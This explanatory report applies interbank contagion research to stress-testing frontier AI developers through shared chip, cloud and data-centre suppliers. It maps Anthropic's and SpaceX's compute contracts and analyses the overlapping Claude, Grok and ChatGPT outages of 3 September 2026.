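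Suppose two identical banks each have equity of 5 and outside assets of 90, and each has lent the other 10. If outside assets fall by 1%, each bank loses 0.9, or 18% of its equity. Each then marks down its loan to the other by 18%, losing another 1.8, or 36% of its equity, which brings its total loss to 54% of equity.

The second round is twice as large as the first because each bank has lent the other twice its own equity. Across a whole system, the second round is roughly the first-round loss multiplied by the average ratio of interbank lending to equity. In 2006 that ratio was often above one. *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reports that the median bank's interbank assets exceeded its equity in five of eight developed countries. For many European banks, interbank assets were at least five times equity.

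Battiston and colleagues modelled a 1% fall in the outside assets of 183 listed EU banks for each year from 2008 to 2013. Loans between individual banks are mostly confidential, so the team generated 100 possible networks for each year from the banks' total lending and borrowing. The losses that spread through interbank loans were at least as large as the direct losses. Adding fire sales, which the team calls the "third round", increased losses further.

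The extra losses also varied between banks. Counting only direct losses, the researchers estimated the value at risk at 15% of equity for HSBC and 14% for Intesa Sanpaolo. After losses had spread through the interbank network, the figures were 28% and 22%. Testing each bank alone would have made the two look about equally vulnerable.

The size of these results depends heavily on how much a loss of equity reduces the value of a bank's debt. After the direct shock in the example, each bank still has assets of 99.1 and debts of 95, so it could repay everyone in full, but the formula cuts the value of its debt by 18%. Battiston and colleagues use a straight line as an approximation, though they accept that small losses may have little or no effect on the value of debt and that the true relationship is probably S-shaped.

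Banks write down claims on counterparties that have not defaulted. The Basel Committee found that such write-downs caused about two-thirds of the losses from counterparty credit risk in the 2007–09 crisis, and defaults caused the rest. But banks make these adjustments mainly on derivatives. *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico, 2016) notes that banks do not revalue ordinary interbank loans in this way, and uses such loans only as a benchmark. DebtRank therefore models a real source of loss, but applying it to interbank loans probably exaggerates how quickly that loss appears.

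### Why chains of defaults are usually short

Simulations in which losses spread only through defaults have usually produced little contagion. Upper reviewed simulations of interbank lending in many countries and concluded that contagious defaults were unlikely but could bring down a substantial part of the banking system in some countries. He knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on its loans to other banks. The closest case was the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, in 1974.

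The lack of real cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments often step in before a chain of defaults can begin. Upper cites a study of 104 bank failures in which almost three-quarters involved a bailout. The simulations also overstate contagion in some ways and understate it in others. Many assume that a failed bank pays its other creditors before other banks, which exaggerates contagion where banks rank equally with those creditors. They also assume that a failing bank can sell its assets at full value, which leaves out the effect of fire sales. Upper thought the models might identify banks whose failure could spread, but considered them less suitable for stress testing because the banks in them hardly react.

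*How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) gives a mathematical reason for the small results. In one example, a bank at the center of the network has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to creditors outside the banking system and 10 to each of four smaller banks, so its equity is 10. Each smaller bank has equity of 5.

A loss of 10 wipes out the central bank's equity, but it can still repay its debts in full, so the other banks lose nothing. If it loses 80, it has assets of 70 against debts of 140 and pays every creditor half. Each smaller bank then receives 5 instead of 10, which exactly wipes out its equity. All five banks default only if the central bank loses more than 80. Direct losses totaling a little over 30 could also make all five default, if just over 10 fell on the central bank and just over 5 on each of the others.

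A chain of failures is hard to start because the equity of the bank at the center of the network absorbs the first losses and its outside creditors bear most of the rest. A recession that hits all five banks is therefore often a more likely cause of joint failure than a chain that starts at one of them. A single-bank test can capture joint failure from a recession if it gives every bank the same scenario.

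Glasserman and Young also calculate an upper limit on the expected loss that links between banks can add. For a wide range of possible shocks,

expected losses with links ÷ expected losses without links ≤ 1 + δ ÷ (1 − β).

Here δ is the highest probability that any bank's direct losses wipe out its equity, and β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other financial institutions. The estimated value of β from European data is 0.43. If δ is no more than 1%, the links add at most 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.43), or 1.75%.

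That number is an average over mild and severe shocks, whereas a stress test models a severe scenario, in which failures may be far more likely than 1%. If δ were 10%, the same formula would allow an increase of up to 17.5%. The calculation also covers only losses that pass from a defaulting bank to its creditors. Glasserman and Young emphasize that fire sales, a general loss of funding or falling confidence could cause much larger losses, and they expect falling confidence to matter considerably more than domino effects.

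Visentin and colleagues explain why the default-only models and DebtRank disagree so much. In the standard default-only model, published by Eisenberg and Noe in 2001, the total loss after contagion exactly equals the initial loss on outside assets. Links between banks determine who bears the loss but cannot increase it, so the model cannot be used to test for amplification. The two losses are equal only if everyone knows the value of every asset and debt, failed banks sell their assets immediately at full value, and bankruptcy costs nothing.

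One study compared five models of financial contagion using data on 50 large European banks. In one simulation for 2010, when outside assets fell by less than 1.5%, the default-only models showed almost no contagion because hardly any bank had defaulted, while DebtRank already showed substantial losses. When outside assets fell by more than 3%, the models gave similar results, since most banks had failed in the first round and had little equity left to lose. The choice of model therefore matters most for smaller shocks, which weaken many banks but bankrupt few.

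### Why several small channels can do large damage

Studying each channel separately can make all of them look harmless. Suppose a bank can lose 4 before it fails. Another bank's default would cost it 3 and a fire sale elsewhere would cost it 2, so it could survive either one. If both happen, it loses 5 and fails, and its creditors then face losses that neither event would have caused alone.

Farmer and colleagues measured this effect by switching four channels on and off: defaults on loans between banks, falls in the price of assets that several banks own, withdrawals of funding, and demands for more collateral. They gave the banks larger buffers than in the standard version of the model so that no single channel would overwhelm them. Defaults on interbank loans alone caused about 20% of banks to fail in a systemic event, while each of the other three channels alone caused no failures. With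 all four operating, about 80% failed. Across their experiments, adding up the separate effects understated the combined damage by a factor of up to 5.5.

The result helps reconcile the evidence, because Upper, as well as Glasserman and Young, can be right that defaults alone rarely bring down a banking system even though a model that combines defaults with fire sales shows a collapse. A supervisor who tests for each kind of contagion separately and finds little each time has not shown that the system is safe.

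Shocks can also spread through supply links and financial links together. *A data-driven econo-financial stress-testing framework* (Fialkowski, Diem and colleagues, 2025) models 243,339 Hungarian companies, about 1.1 million supplier-buyer links, and the country's bank loans. It applies a shock based on employment data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. When a company in the model cuts production, its customers lose supplies and its suppliers lose orders. Some of those companies then lose enough money to default on their bank loans. The model uses a later version of DebtRank to calculate how the banks' losses spread to other banks.

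Contagion between banks was 70% larger when the model included supply-chain disruption. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that a bank recovers nothing from a company that defaults. But the same mechanism could affect lenders to AI developers. A developer that cannot get chips may be unable to serve its customers, and its lenders may then lose money even though they have no direct connection to the chip maker.

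### When amplification is large

The main estimates measure different things, so they cannot be averaged into one figure.

| Study | Comparison | What the second round adds |
|---|---|---|
| Glasserman and Young | Average losses with and without links between banks, counting only contagion through defaults | At most 1.75%, if each bank's risk of failing directly is no more than 1% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Banks' CET1 losses in one quarter, with and without reactions | 12% |
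| Battiston and colleagues | Equity losses with and without write-downs of interbank loans | 100% or more |
| Farmer and colleagues | Share of banks failing in a systemic event, at half the EBA's 2018 losses | From none to about 10% or 90%, depending on how banks fail |

They do agree on some of the conditions that make amplification worse, including thin buffers. When Farmer and colleagues tripled banks' risk-based buffers, the sudden rise in failures began at 1.2 times the EBA's losses. With standard buffers and disorderly failures, it began almost as soon as there was any shock. Glasserman and Young recall in *Contagion in Financial Networks* that before the 2008 crisis, some banks had extremely thin buffers and large institutions had come to rely more on short-term funding.

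When institutions hold similar assets, each one's sales do more damage to the others. Grassi and colleagues found that institutions of the same type tend to own similar securities, so a fund's forced sales hurt other funds most. Diversifying can make one institution safer, but if all institutions diversify in the same way, they are exposed to the same price falls. A test of one institution can show that its portfolio is well diversified but not that its competitors have the same portfolio.

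The damage also depends on how many institutions react at once and whether anyone can buy what they sell. In the 2020 model, the channels reinforced one another much less when banks could sell without moving prices. Some hedge funds might buy when banks have to sell, which would soften the shock, but they may have to sell as well if their own lenders withdraw funding. Some borrowers in the Bank of England's exercise similarly misjudged who could help them when they overestimated how much repo funding they could get.

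Finally, thresholds can turn a small increase in the shock into a large increase in the damage. A bank may sell nothing until its capital falls to a certain level, and may pay all its debts until the day it defaults. Upper describes simulations in which more lending between banks at first made no difference to contagion because capital absorbed the losses, but past a certain point contagion rose quickly. A test with only one scenario can easily fall just short of such a point, so it helps to run the same shock at several sizes, as Farmer and colleagues did from zero to twice the EBA's losses.

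## Mapping the suppliers that AI developers share

Battiston and colleagues had to guess which banks had lent to which. Anyone stress-testing frontier AI developers can do better because far fewer firms are involved. A few developers rent much of their compute from a few suppliers, and two of these companies, Anthropic and SpaceX, described their contracts at length in 2026 because they were preparing to go public. The first task is to map which companies depend on which, layer by layer.

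### The layers, from chip factory to software

Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, called GPUs, that developers rent. Anthropic also uses AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before first selling shares to the public (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia, though in 2025 it agreed to buy AMD chips and to design its own with Broadcom. Google mostly uses its own TPUs.

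One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in mid-2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, reports that Anthropic's filing describes its reliance on a few makers of chips and memory, mainly based in East Asia.

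If TSMC halted production, existing chips would keep working, and developers would notice the halt later, when new capacity failed to arrive. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A scenario for a halt in chip production therefore has to run for a year or more, while a few hours may be enough for a cloud outage.

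The chips sit in data centres, often owned by little-known companies. Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of data-centre development and operations. Some of its planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, which protects them from regional grid failures but makes them depend on a gas supply. Other data centres share a grid even when rival companies own them. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at nearly the same moment. Demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to act to keep the voltage stable.

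Developers overlap most visibly in the cloud. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it also rents from SpaceX. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic plans at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, with at least $389.9 billion, or about 82%, from these four. These figures measure future spending, not the chips in use today. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and it also used Google's cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers. Google and Meta own most of their data centres, but Google also rents from SpaceX and Meta from CoreWeave.

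Traffic between users and data centres often passes through a content-delivery network, a company whose servers speed up web traffic and block attacks. On 18 November 2025, a fault at one such company, Cloudflare, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Spreading the models over more clouds would not have helped, because the developers' chips were working but users could not reach them.

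Developers also pay contractors to recruit people who write and grade training examples. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest of these contractors, for about $14 billion. OpenAI then stopped using Scale, and Google reportedly planned to do the same, since neither wanted a competitor's partner to see what it was training its models to do. Losing a contractor can delay a developer's next model, though it does not interrupt a running service.

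The last layer is shared software, much of it free. Many developers build models with PyTorch, an open-source toolkit. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package under the name of one of PyTorch's components, and for five days people who installed the test version of PyTorch in the usual way received it. The attack did not affect the stable version. If it had, a company running PyTorch on three clouds could have installed the same malicious code on all three.

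### What Anthropic rents from SpaceX

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had acquired his AI lab, xAI. Anthropic confirmed in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) explains why Anthropic needed the capacity quickly. The company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they were growing at an annualised rate of 80-fold, and it had been limiting how much customers could use.

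SpaceX disclosed the price in its S-1 later that month. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion, and *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure. According to the passage of the filing that Willison (2026) quotes, the price covers capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", the second of which is a newer data centre, also in Memphis. Dividing $1.25 billion by Colossus 1's 220,000 GPUs would therefore overstate the rent per chip.

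The companies have since enlarged the arrangement. Forlini reports a series of deals between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that two agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, given no earlier than January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that either side could have left by early November 2026 under the earlier terms. Because of these changes, a map of shared suppliers drawn in June would have been badly out of date by October.

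Google and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, also rent computing capacity from SpaceX, as Anthropic does. *SpaceX*, by robonomics, quotes the terms of a contract under which Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. After 2026, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. In late November, Musk said that Google wanted more capacity (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Reflection AI pays $150 million a month (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

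Robonomics estimated, before the later deals, that Anthropic and Google together lease about 205,000 of the 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2. SpaceX was also training its own model, Grok 5, there. If the estimate is right, a fire or power failure at one site could disrupt three competing developers at once. But the contract terms that robonomics quotes do not specify where Google's chips are, so a supervisor would have to ask.

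### When the supplier is also a rival

SpaceX's Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have their own AI models. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn enough about its business to compete with it better. SpaceX told its investors that leasing out unused capacity still allowed "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives".

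When chips are scarce, a supplier that also develops AI has to choose between its customers and itself, which can create a second-round effect. If SpaceX's data centres failed, Anthropic and Google would both lose the chips they rent there. To keep its own services running, Google might then hold back chips that it would otherwise have rented to Anthropic. Some Claude users might also switch to Google's Gemini, increasing Google's need for chips just as Anthropic was asking for more. A test of Anthropic alone would miss this effect and could easily count Google as the fallback.

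Google might not behave that way. Its contracts may forbid it, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and buy its models. SpaceX also has a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a tenant, because it received 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from a client it called "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*).

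Notice periods give a tenant some protection, but perhaps not enough. If a supplier gives 90 days' notice and new compute takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, the tenant could wait 9 to 15 months after the notice period ends for a replacement. It can replace the compute sooner only if somebody has idle chips. Anthropic found some in May 2026 and could start using them within weeks, but another developer looking for 220,000 GPUs at the same time might have found none.

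### Three ways to fail together

Insurers have their own reason to study shared suppliers. If one event leads thousands of customers to claim at once, premiums that looked adequate for each customer may not cover the total. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) urge them to model how it arises from AI. They point out that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect at one could affect many insured businesses at once. The shared supplier in this case is the AI developer, while a stress test of developers would look one step further up the supply chain, at the suppliers that developers share.

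Insurance research distinguishes between a single point of failure, correlated loss and systemic interaction. The three often look alike from outside, particularly when several AI services fail on the same day, as they did on 3 September 2026.

A single point of failure is a component that several firms rely on directly. If Colossus 2 loses power, every developer with chips there loses the use of them. The remedy is a backup that does not depend on the same component.

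In a correlated loss, firms suffer together because they have the same weakness or face the same conditions, even though no shared component has broken. Two developers might run separate copies of the same faulty software in different data centres, or a heatwave might force several sites to slow their chips. A second data centre gives little protection if it runs the same software or has the same weather, so developers need backups that don't share the weakness or conditions that caused the loss.

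A systemic interaction happens when one firm's response to trouble harms another, as when the two firms in the earlier example both planned to move to the same spare data centre. The catastrophes that Trout and colleagues want modelled include a version of this problem, in which failures emerge from the combined behaviour of many AI agents.

A test of one developer can cover a single point of failure by including the loss of that supplier in its scenario, and a correlated loss by making the developer's main system and its backup fail together. But it cannot calculate a systemic interaction, because it does not model what the other developers will do.

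### Turning the map into a table

The simplest way to record the map is a table of developers against suppliers. Here is part of one for the cloud layer. A question mark means the two companies may have a contract not shown here.

| Developer | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rents | Rents | Rents | Rents; about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery |
| OpenAI | Rents | Rents | Rents | ? |
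| Google | ? | Owns | ? | Rents about 110,000 GPUs |
| Reflection AI | ? | ? | ? | Rents; $150 million a month |
| SpaceX (Grok) | ? | ? | ? | Owns |

The table shows which suppliers developers share but not how much each overlap matters. To judge that, the test's designer needs to know how much of a developer's capacity comes from the supplier, how long the developer would need to switch, and how much spare capacity it could switch to.

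Spending is a poor measure of how much of a developer's computing a supplier provides. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, equal to about half its compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter. It said this compute cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity, so the short-term suppliers must have provided a smaller share of its computing than of its expense.

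A supplier's importance also depends on how the developer uses its chips. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said in May that the company would use Colossus for inference, or running finished models for users. If a supplier provides 20% of a developer's chips but half of those that answer users, the 20% figure would greatly understate the harm from a sudden outage. The table should therefore record training and inference separately.

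The time needed to switch suppliers depends on the layer and the developer's preparation. Moving traffic to a second cloud might take minutes if the model is already running there, or days if engineers must first adapt it to a different chip. Estimates should come from a rehearsal, because a developer that has never moved a heavy load between suppliers can only guess how long it would take.

Spare capacity belongs to the supplier, so the builder should record it once per supplier, not once per developer. Otherwise two developers could both count the same 10,000 idle chips.

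### Suppliers behind the suppliers

Even a complete table of direct contracts can miss a shared dependency, because suppliers have their own suppliers. For example, a developer might rent from three clouds, P, Q and R, where P and Q keep some of their chips in buildings owned by the same landlord, L.

| Cloud | Share of the developer's capacity | Part of that share in L's buildings | Developer's exposure to L |
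|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Q | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| R | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

The developer has no contract with L, but L can take out half its capacity, as much as its largest cloud. In general,

exposure to hidden supplier h = Σₖ sₖ × rₖₕ,

where sₖ is the share of the developer's capacity that comes from direct supplier k, and rₖₕ is the part of that share that relies on h.

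The 40% has to be the share for this developer's chips, not for P's chips in general. Exposure rises to 80% if P keeps all of this developer's chips in L's buildings and falls to 30% if it keeps none there. P may be the only party that knows the actual share. The developer cannot find it in its own contracts, so a test that relies only on developers' answers would miss it.

The same calculation for TSMC gives a figure close to 100% for Anthropic, because TSMC makes all four types of chip that Anthropic uses. Broadcom, another hidden link, worked with Google on TPUs and with OpenAI on a separate chip, so trouble at Broadcom could delay new capacity for developers that seem to have chosen different hardware.

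### What outsiders can and cannot see

Supplier links are easiest to trace for Anthropic and SpaceX because both had to describe their risks and largest contracts to investors, but outsiders still have to piece them together. Anthropic did not name the seller of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, and SpaceX did not name Customer B, which paid it $5.028 billion in the same quarter. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match but does not treat it as proof that the two amounts refer to the same purchases.

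The public cannot always read these contracts. When US regulators asked SpaceX in May whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic, SpaceX cited the 90-day exit as its reason for leaving them out. In September SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, announced another hosting contract, worth $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, without naming the customer. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) treats the customer as new. But Anthropic was signing further deals with SpaceX around then, so outsiders cannot rule out that it was the customer.

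Companies publish even less about the details that would determine what happens in a crisis, such as which building holds each developer's chips, which power line feeds it, who has priority in a shortage, and how much capacity is idle at a given hour. Hyperscalers have good commercial and security reasons to keep this confidential, so a supervisor would need their cooperation or the legal power to demand the data.

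A public map can still show which suppliers to ask about first and disprove an assumption that two developers are independent. An empty cell doesn't establish independence, though, because it may only mean that nobody has announced a contract.

### Do several clouds give real protection?

Large developers could object that they have already dealt with the problem. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to different chips and clouds, partly to depend less on any one supplier. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, says spreading its compute this way gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller AI lab has.

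That is a good argument when the remaining suppliers have room. If a developer loses a share s of its capacity, it can keep everything running only if

u ≤ 1 − s,

where u is the share of its original capacity that it was using. A developer with four equal suppliers can lose one of them without any interruption if it was using no more than 75% of its chips. If it was using 95%, the remaining chips can handle only 75/95 of the work, or about 79%. It then has to turn users away, find more chips or stop some other work. The formula also assumes that any of the remaining chips can do any of the work.

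Anthropic seems to have little spare computing capacity. It told investors that it had consistently operated in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In October 2026 it was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by the analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits were allowances in customers' plans, so not all of them are evidence of full data centres.

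A developer that is short of compute for customers can still have a large reserve, because it also uses chips for research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate from the company's S-1 that less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If spending were proportional to capacity and every chip could do every job, Anthropic could lose two-thirds of its chips and still serve all its customers by pausing research.

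Neither condition holds exactly. Some research chips may be in the wrong place or lack the software to serve users, and some may be at the supplier that has failed. But this reserve could still make a short outage much less harmful than we would expect from the usage figures. Pausing research for an afternoon does little harm, but a six-month pause could delay new models and safety work, so a test should count lost research as well as lost service.

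Future capacity does not help in an outage either, so in a test of what happens tomorrow, the builder should count only chips that are running. Rolfes distinguishes between capacity that Anthropic has contracted and capacity that is online, with power and permits. Of about $895 billion in commitments, some $214 billion is for arrangements that a party has the right to end or that still depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or facilities. Patience reports that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, another company that rents out AI chips, because Lambda missed a deadline for a lease.

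Using several clouds can also introduce a weakness. If one program directs work to all of them, a fault in that program could interrupt service everywhere. The developer needs a way to send work to each cloud without that program.

When developers diversify across the same suppliers, an outage at one supplier affects more of them. If two developers each use a different cloud, an outage at one cloud stops only one developer. If both split their work equally between the two clouds, the same outage takes half the capacity of each. That is an improvement if the other cloud has enough spare chips for both. If it has enough for only one, both developers will try to claim the same chips. The builder of the test should therefore ask each developer which spare chips it expects to use, then ask the suppliers whether anyone else is counting on them.

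## Reading a real joint failure: 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, SpaceX's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT all broke down within a few hours. Single outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Anthropic was already renting chips in Memphis from SpaceX, so anyone with a map of shared suppliers could have expected Claude and Grok to fail together. ChatGPT's failure is harder to explain because the public map shows no contract between OpenAI and SpaceX, although OpenAI does share three cloud suppliers with Anthropic.

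### The timeline

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the official start times for Claude and Grok. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) copies Anthropic's later updates, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports when OpenAI's routing error began and when the company applied a fix. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) reports the Gemini failures, which Google has not confirmed.

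| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 13:00 | Users start to report that Grok is failing |
| About 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Official start of the Grok outage |
| 13:41 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | OpenAI's routing error begins |
| About 14:45 to 15:15 | Outside monitors record failures at Google's Gemini |
| 15:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
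| 15:25 | Only two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have errors |
| 16:16 | Claude recovers |
| 16:55 | OpenAI declares its incident resolved |
| 17:07 | Grok recovers |

SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that runs Grok, blamed "an outage at our Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company named no partner and did not disclose what had failed, though Musk promised "corrective action". Anthropic's spokesperson told Gizmodo that "an infrastructure issue" had caused a partial outage (*All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*). OpenAI cited a routing error, which usually means a fault in how a company directs requests to its servers. When Xinhua reported on the outages on 4 September, no company had confirmed a common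 cause.

The length of the overlap depends on which OpenAI times one uses. Ticong (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three services had problems for 93 minutes, from 14:43 to 16:16. If ChatGPT had recovered at 15:17, the overlap would be only 34 minutes. OpenAI's public updates, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), start at 14:58 and do not mention monitoring a recovery until 15:50. Xinhua describes a second period of errors after the first fix, so ChatGPT may have failed twice.

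### What each explanation predicts

The overlap could have come from a shared site, from coincidence, or from demand spillover, in which users and automated requests move from a failed AI service to its rivals. The evidence would look different in each case.

| | Shared site | Demand spillover | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tenants fail within minutes of one another | A rival fails after the first outage, once its own traffic has risen | The gap between failures follows no pattern |
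| Affected models | Those running at the site | Those that the displaced users ask for | Those that each separate fault happens to reach |
| Traffic | Normal demand, with fewer chips to meet it | A surge before the errors begin | Normal until the failure |
| Data that would decide | Which models ran at the site, and the site's fault log | The rival's requests per minute, with new users counted separately from repeated requests | Each company's own cause and the time it began |

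One explanation need not cover all three services. Claude and Grok could have shared a fault while ChatGPT had its own.

Some news coverage blamed a failure in Microsoft's Azure East US region. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no entry for that region on that day in Microsoft's official history. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime, and Cloudflare denied any significant disruption, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. A failure across one of the big clouds is therefore unlikely, though a smaller fault could have gone unreported.

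### Claude and Grok probably shared a fault

SpaceXAI's statement establishes that the Memphis outage stopped Grok. The evidence that it also disrupted Claude is circumstantial but fairly good. Claude's errors began seven minutes before the official start of Grok's outage, and only some Claude models failed. Anthropic listed Mythos and Fable 5.1, Mythos and Fable 5, and three versions of Opus. Sonnet 5 was not on the list, although it had earlier failed for 19 minutes in an incident that Anthropic logged separately.

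According to IsDown's machine-written summary, Claude users received errors marked "529 Overloaded". A developer would send such errors if it had lost many of its chips while demand stayed the same, but also if its own faulty software had put servers out of use.

"Memphis" could also mean more than one building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists only Anthropic as a user of that data centre. Grok therefore presumably ran at Colossus 2, and the fault must have hit Colossus 2 or something that both sites rely on. Either fault could have reached Claude, because Anthropic has capacity at both sites, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison quotes.

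Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok. Anthropic could have moved its work from the shared site to other suppliers, or it could have repaired a fault of its own. Its public wording is slight evidence against the shared site as the cause. Anthropic had blamed "an issue with an upstream cloud provider" for a different outage on 28 August, but Notebookcheck points out that it made no such attribution on 3 September. It may have preferred not to blame SpaceX in public.

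If the Memphis outage did stop both services, the harm was a first-round effect, which a test of Anthropic alone could have covered.

### Did displaced users bring down ChatGPT?

ITPro reports that some users of the social network X suggested people may have rushed to ChatGPT when Claude and Grok were down, and overloaded it. This would be a second-round effect, which a test of OpenAI alone would miss. The order of events fits this explanation, but most of the other evidence is against it.

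ChatGPT failed 73 minutes after Grok's official start and 80 minutes after Claude's. Software that switches automatically to a backup model does so within seconds or minutes, and people who want an answer rarely wait an hour. Demand could still have built up more slowly, since the working day was beginning in the western United States and traffic was probably rising anyway.

The type of error also fits a routing fault better than an overload. ChatGPT users saw "404" errors and failed logins, according to the machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). A 404 error means the server cannot find the requested page, whereas an overloaded server more often responds slowly or refuses requests.

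ChatGPT also seems too large for traffic from the other two to have overloaded it. On Downdetector, a site where people report outages, ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 US reports, compared with about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. The wide gap supports this, although the figures count complaints rather than users, and one programmer running several Claude agents can need far more computing than someone asking ChatGPT a question.

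A routing error and an overload can happen together. In one earlier outage, which lasted about 40 minutes, OpenAI found that its own routing change had sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, overloading those servers without any surge from outside. In another, OpenAI accidentally removed a file needed for routing, and traffic rose because software kept repeating the failed requests (known as retries). A graph of rising traffic would therefore prove that Claude users had arrived only if it showed that the rise began before ChatGPT's errors and came from new users or from programs that normally use another model.

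The better hint of spillover that day comes from Gemini. Outside monitors recorded its failures from about 14:45 to 15:15, almost exactly the period between the start of OpenAI's routing error and the first fix. ChatGPT's users could put a much heavier load on a rival than Claude's or Grok's could. But Google logged no incident, the times are approximate, and Downdetector collected only about 500 reports for Gemini. If spillover reached Gemini, it caused only a brief slowdown.

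A similar question arose in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had trouble on the same morning. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was down from 14:33 to 17:17 UTC and that the other two recovered sooner. Kowatek's *AI apocalypse?* reproduces a message in which Perplexity told visitors that it was getting many questions and had "reached our capacity". The message is consistent with Perplexity being overwhelmed by a rival's users, but it could also be a standard notice for any outage.

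### How surprising would a coincidence be?

OpenAI has so many incidents that an overlap by chance is easy to believe. Notebookcheck counted 36 on its public list for July and 19 for August. If incidents arrive at random at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance that at least one begins within t hours is

1 − e^(−λt).

Claude, Grok or both had an ongoing incident from 13:23 to 17:07, a period of 3.73 hours. The chance that a new OpenAI incident would begin in that time was about 9% at August's rate and about 17% at July's.

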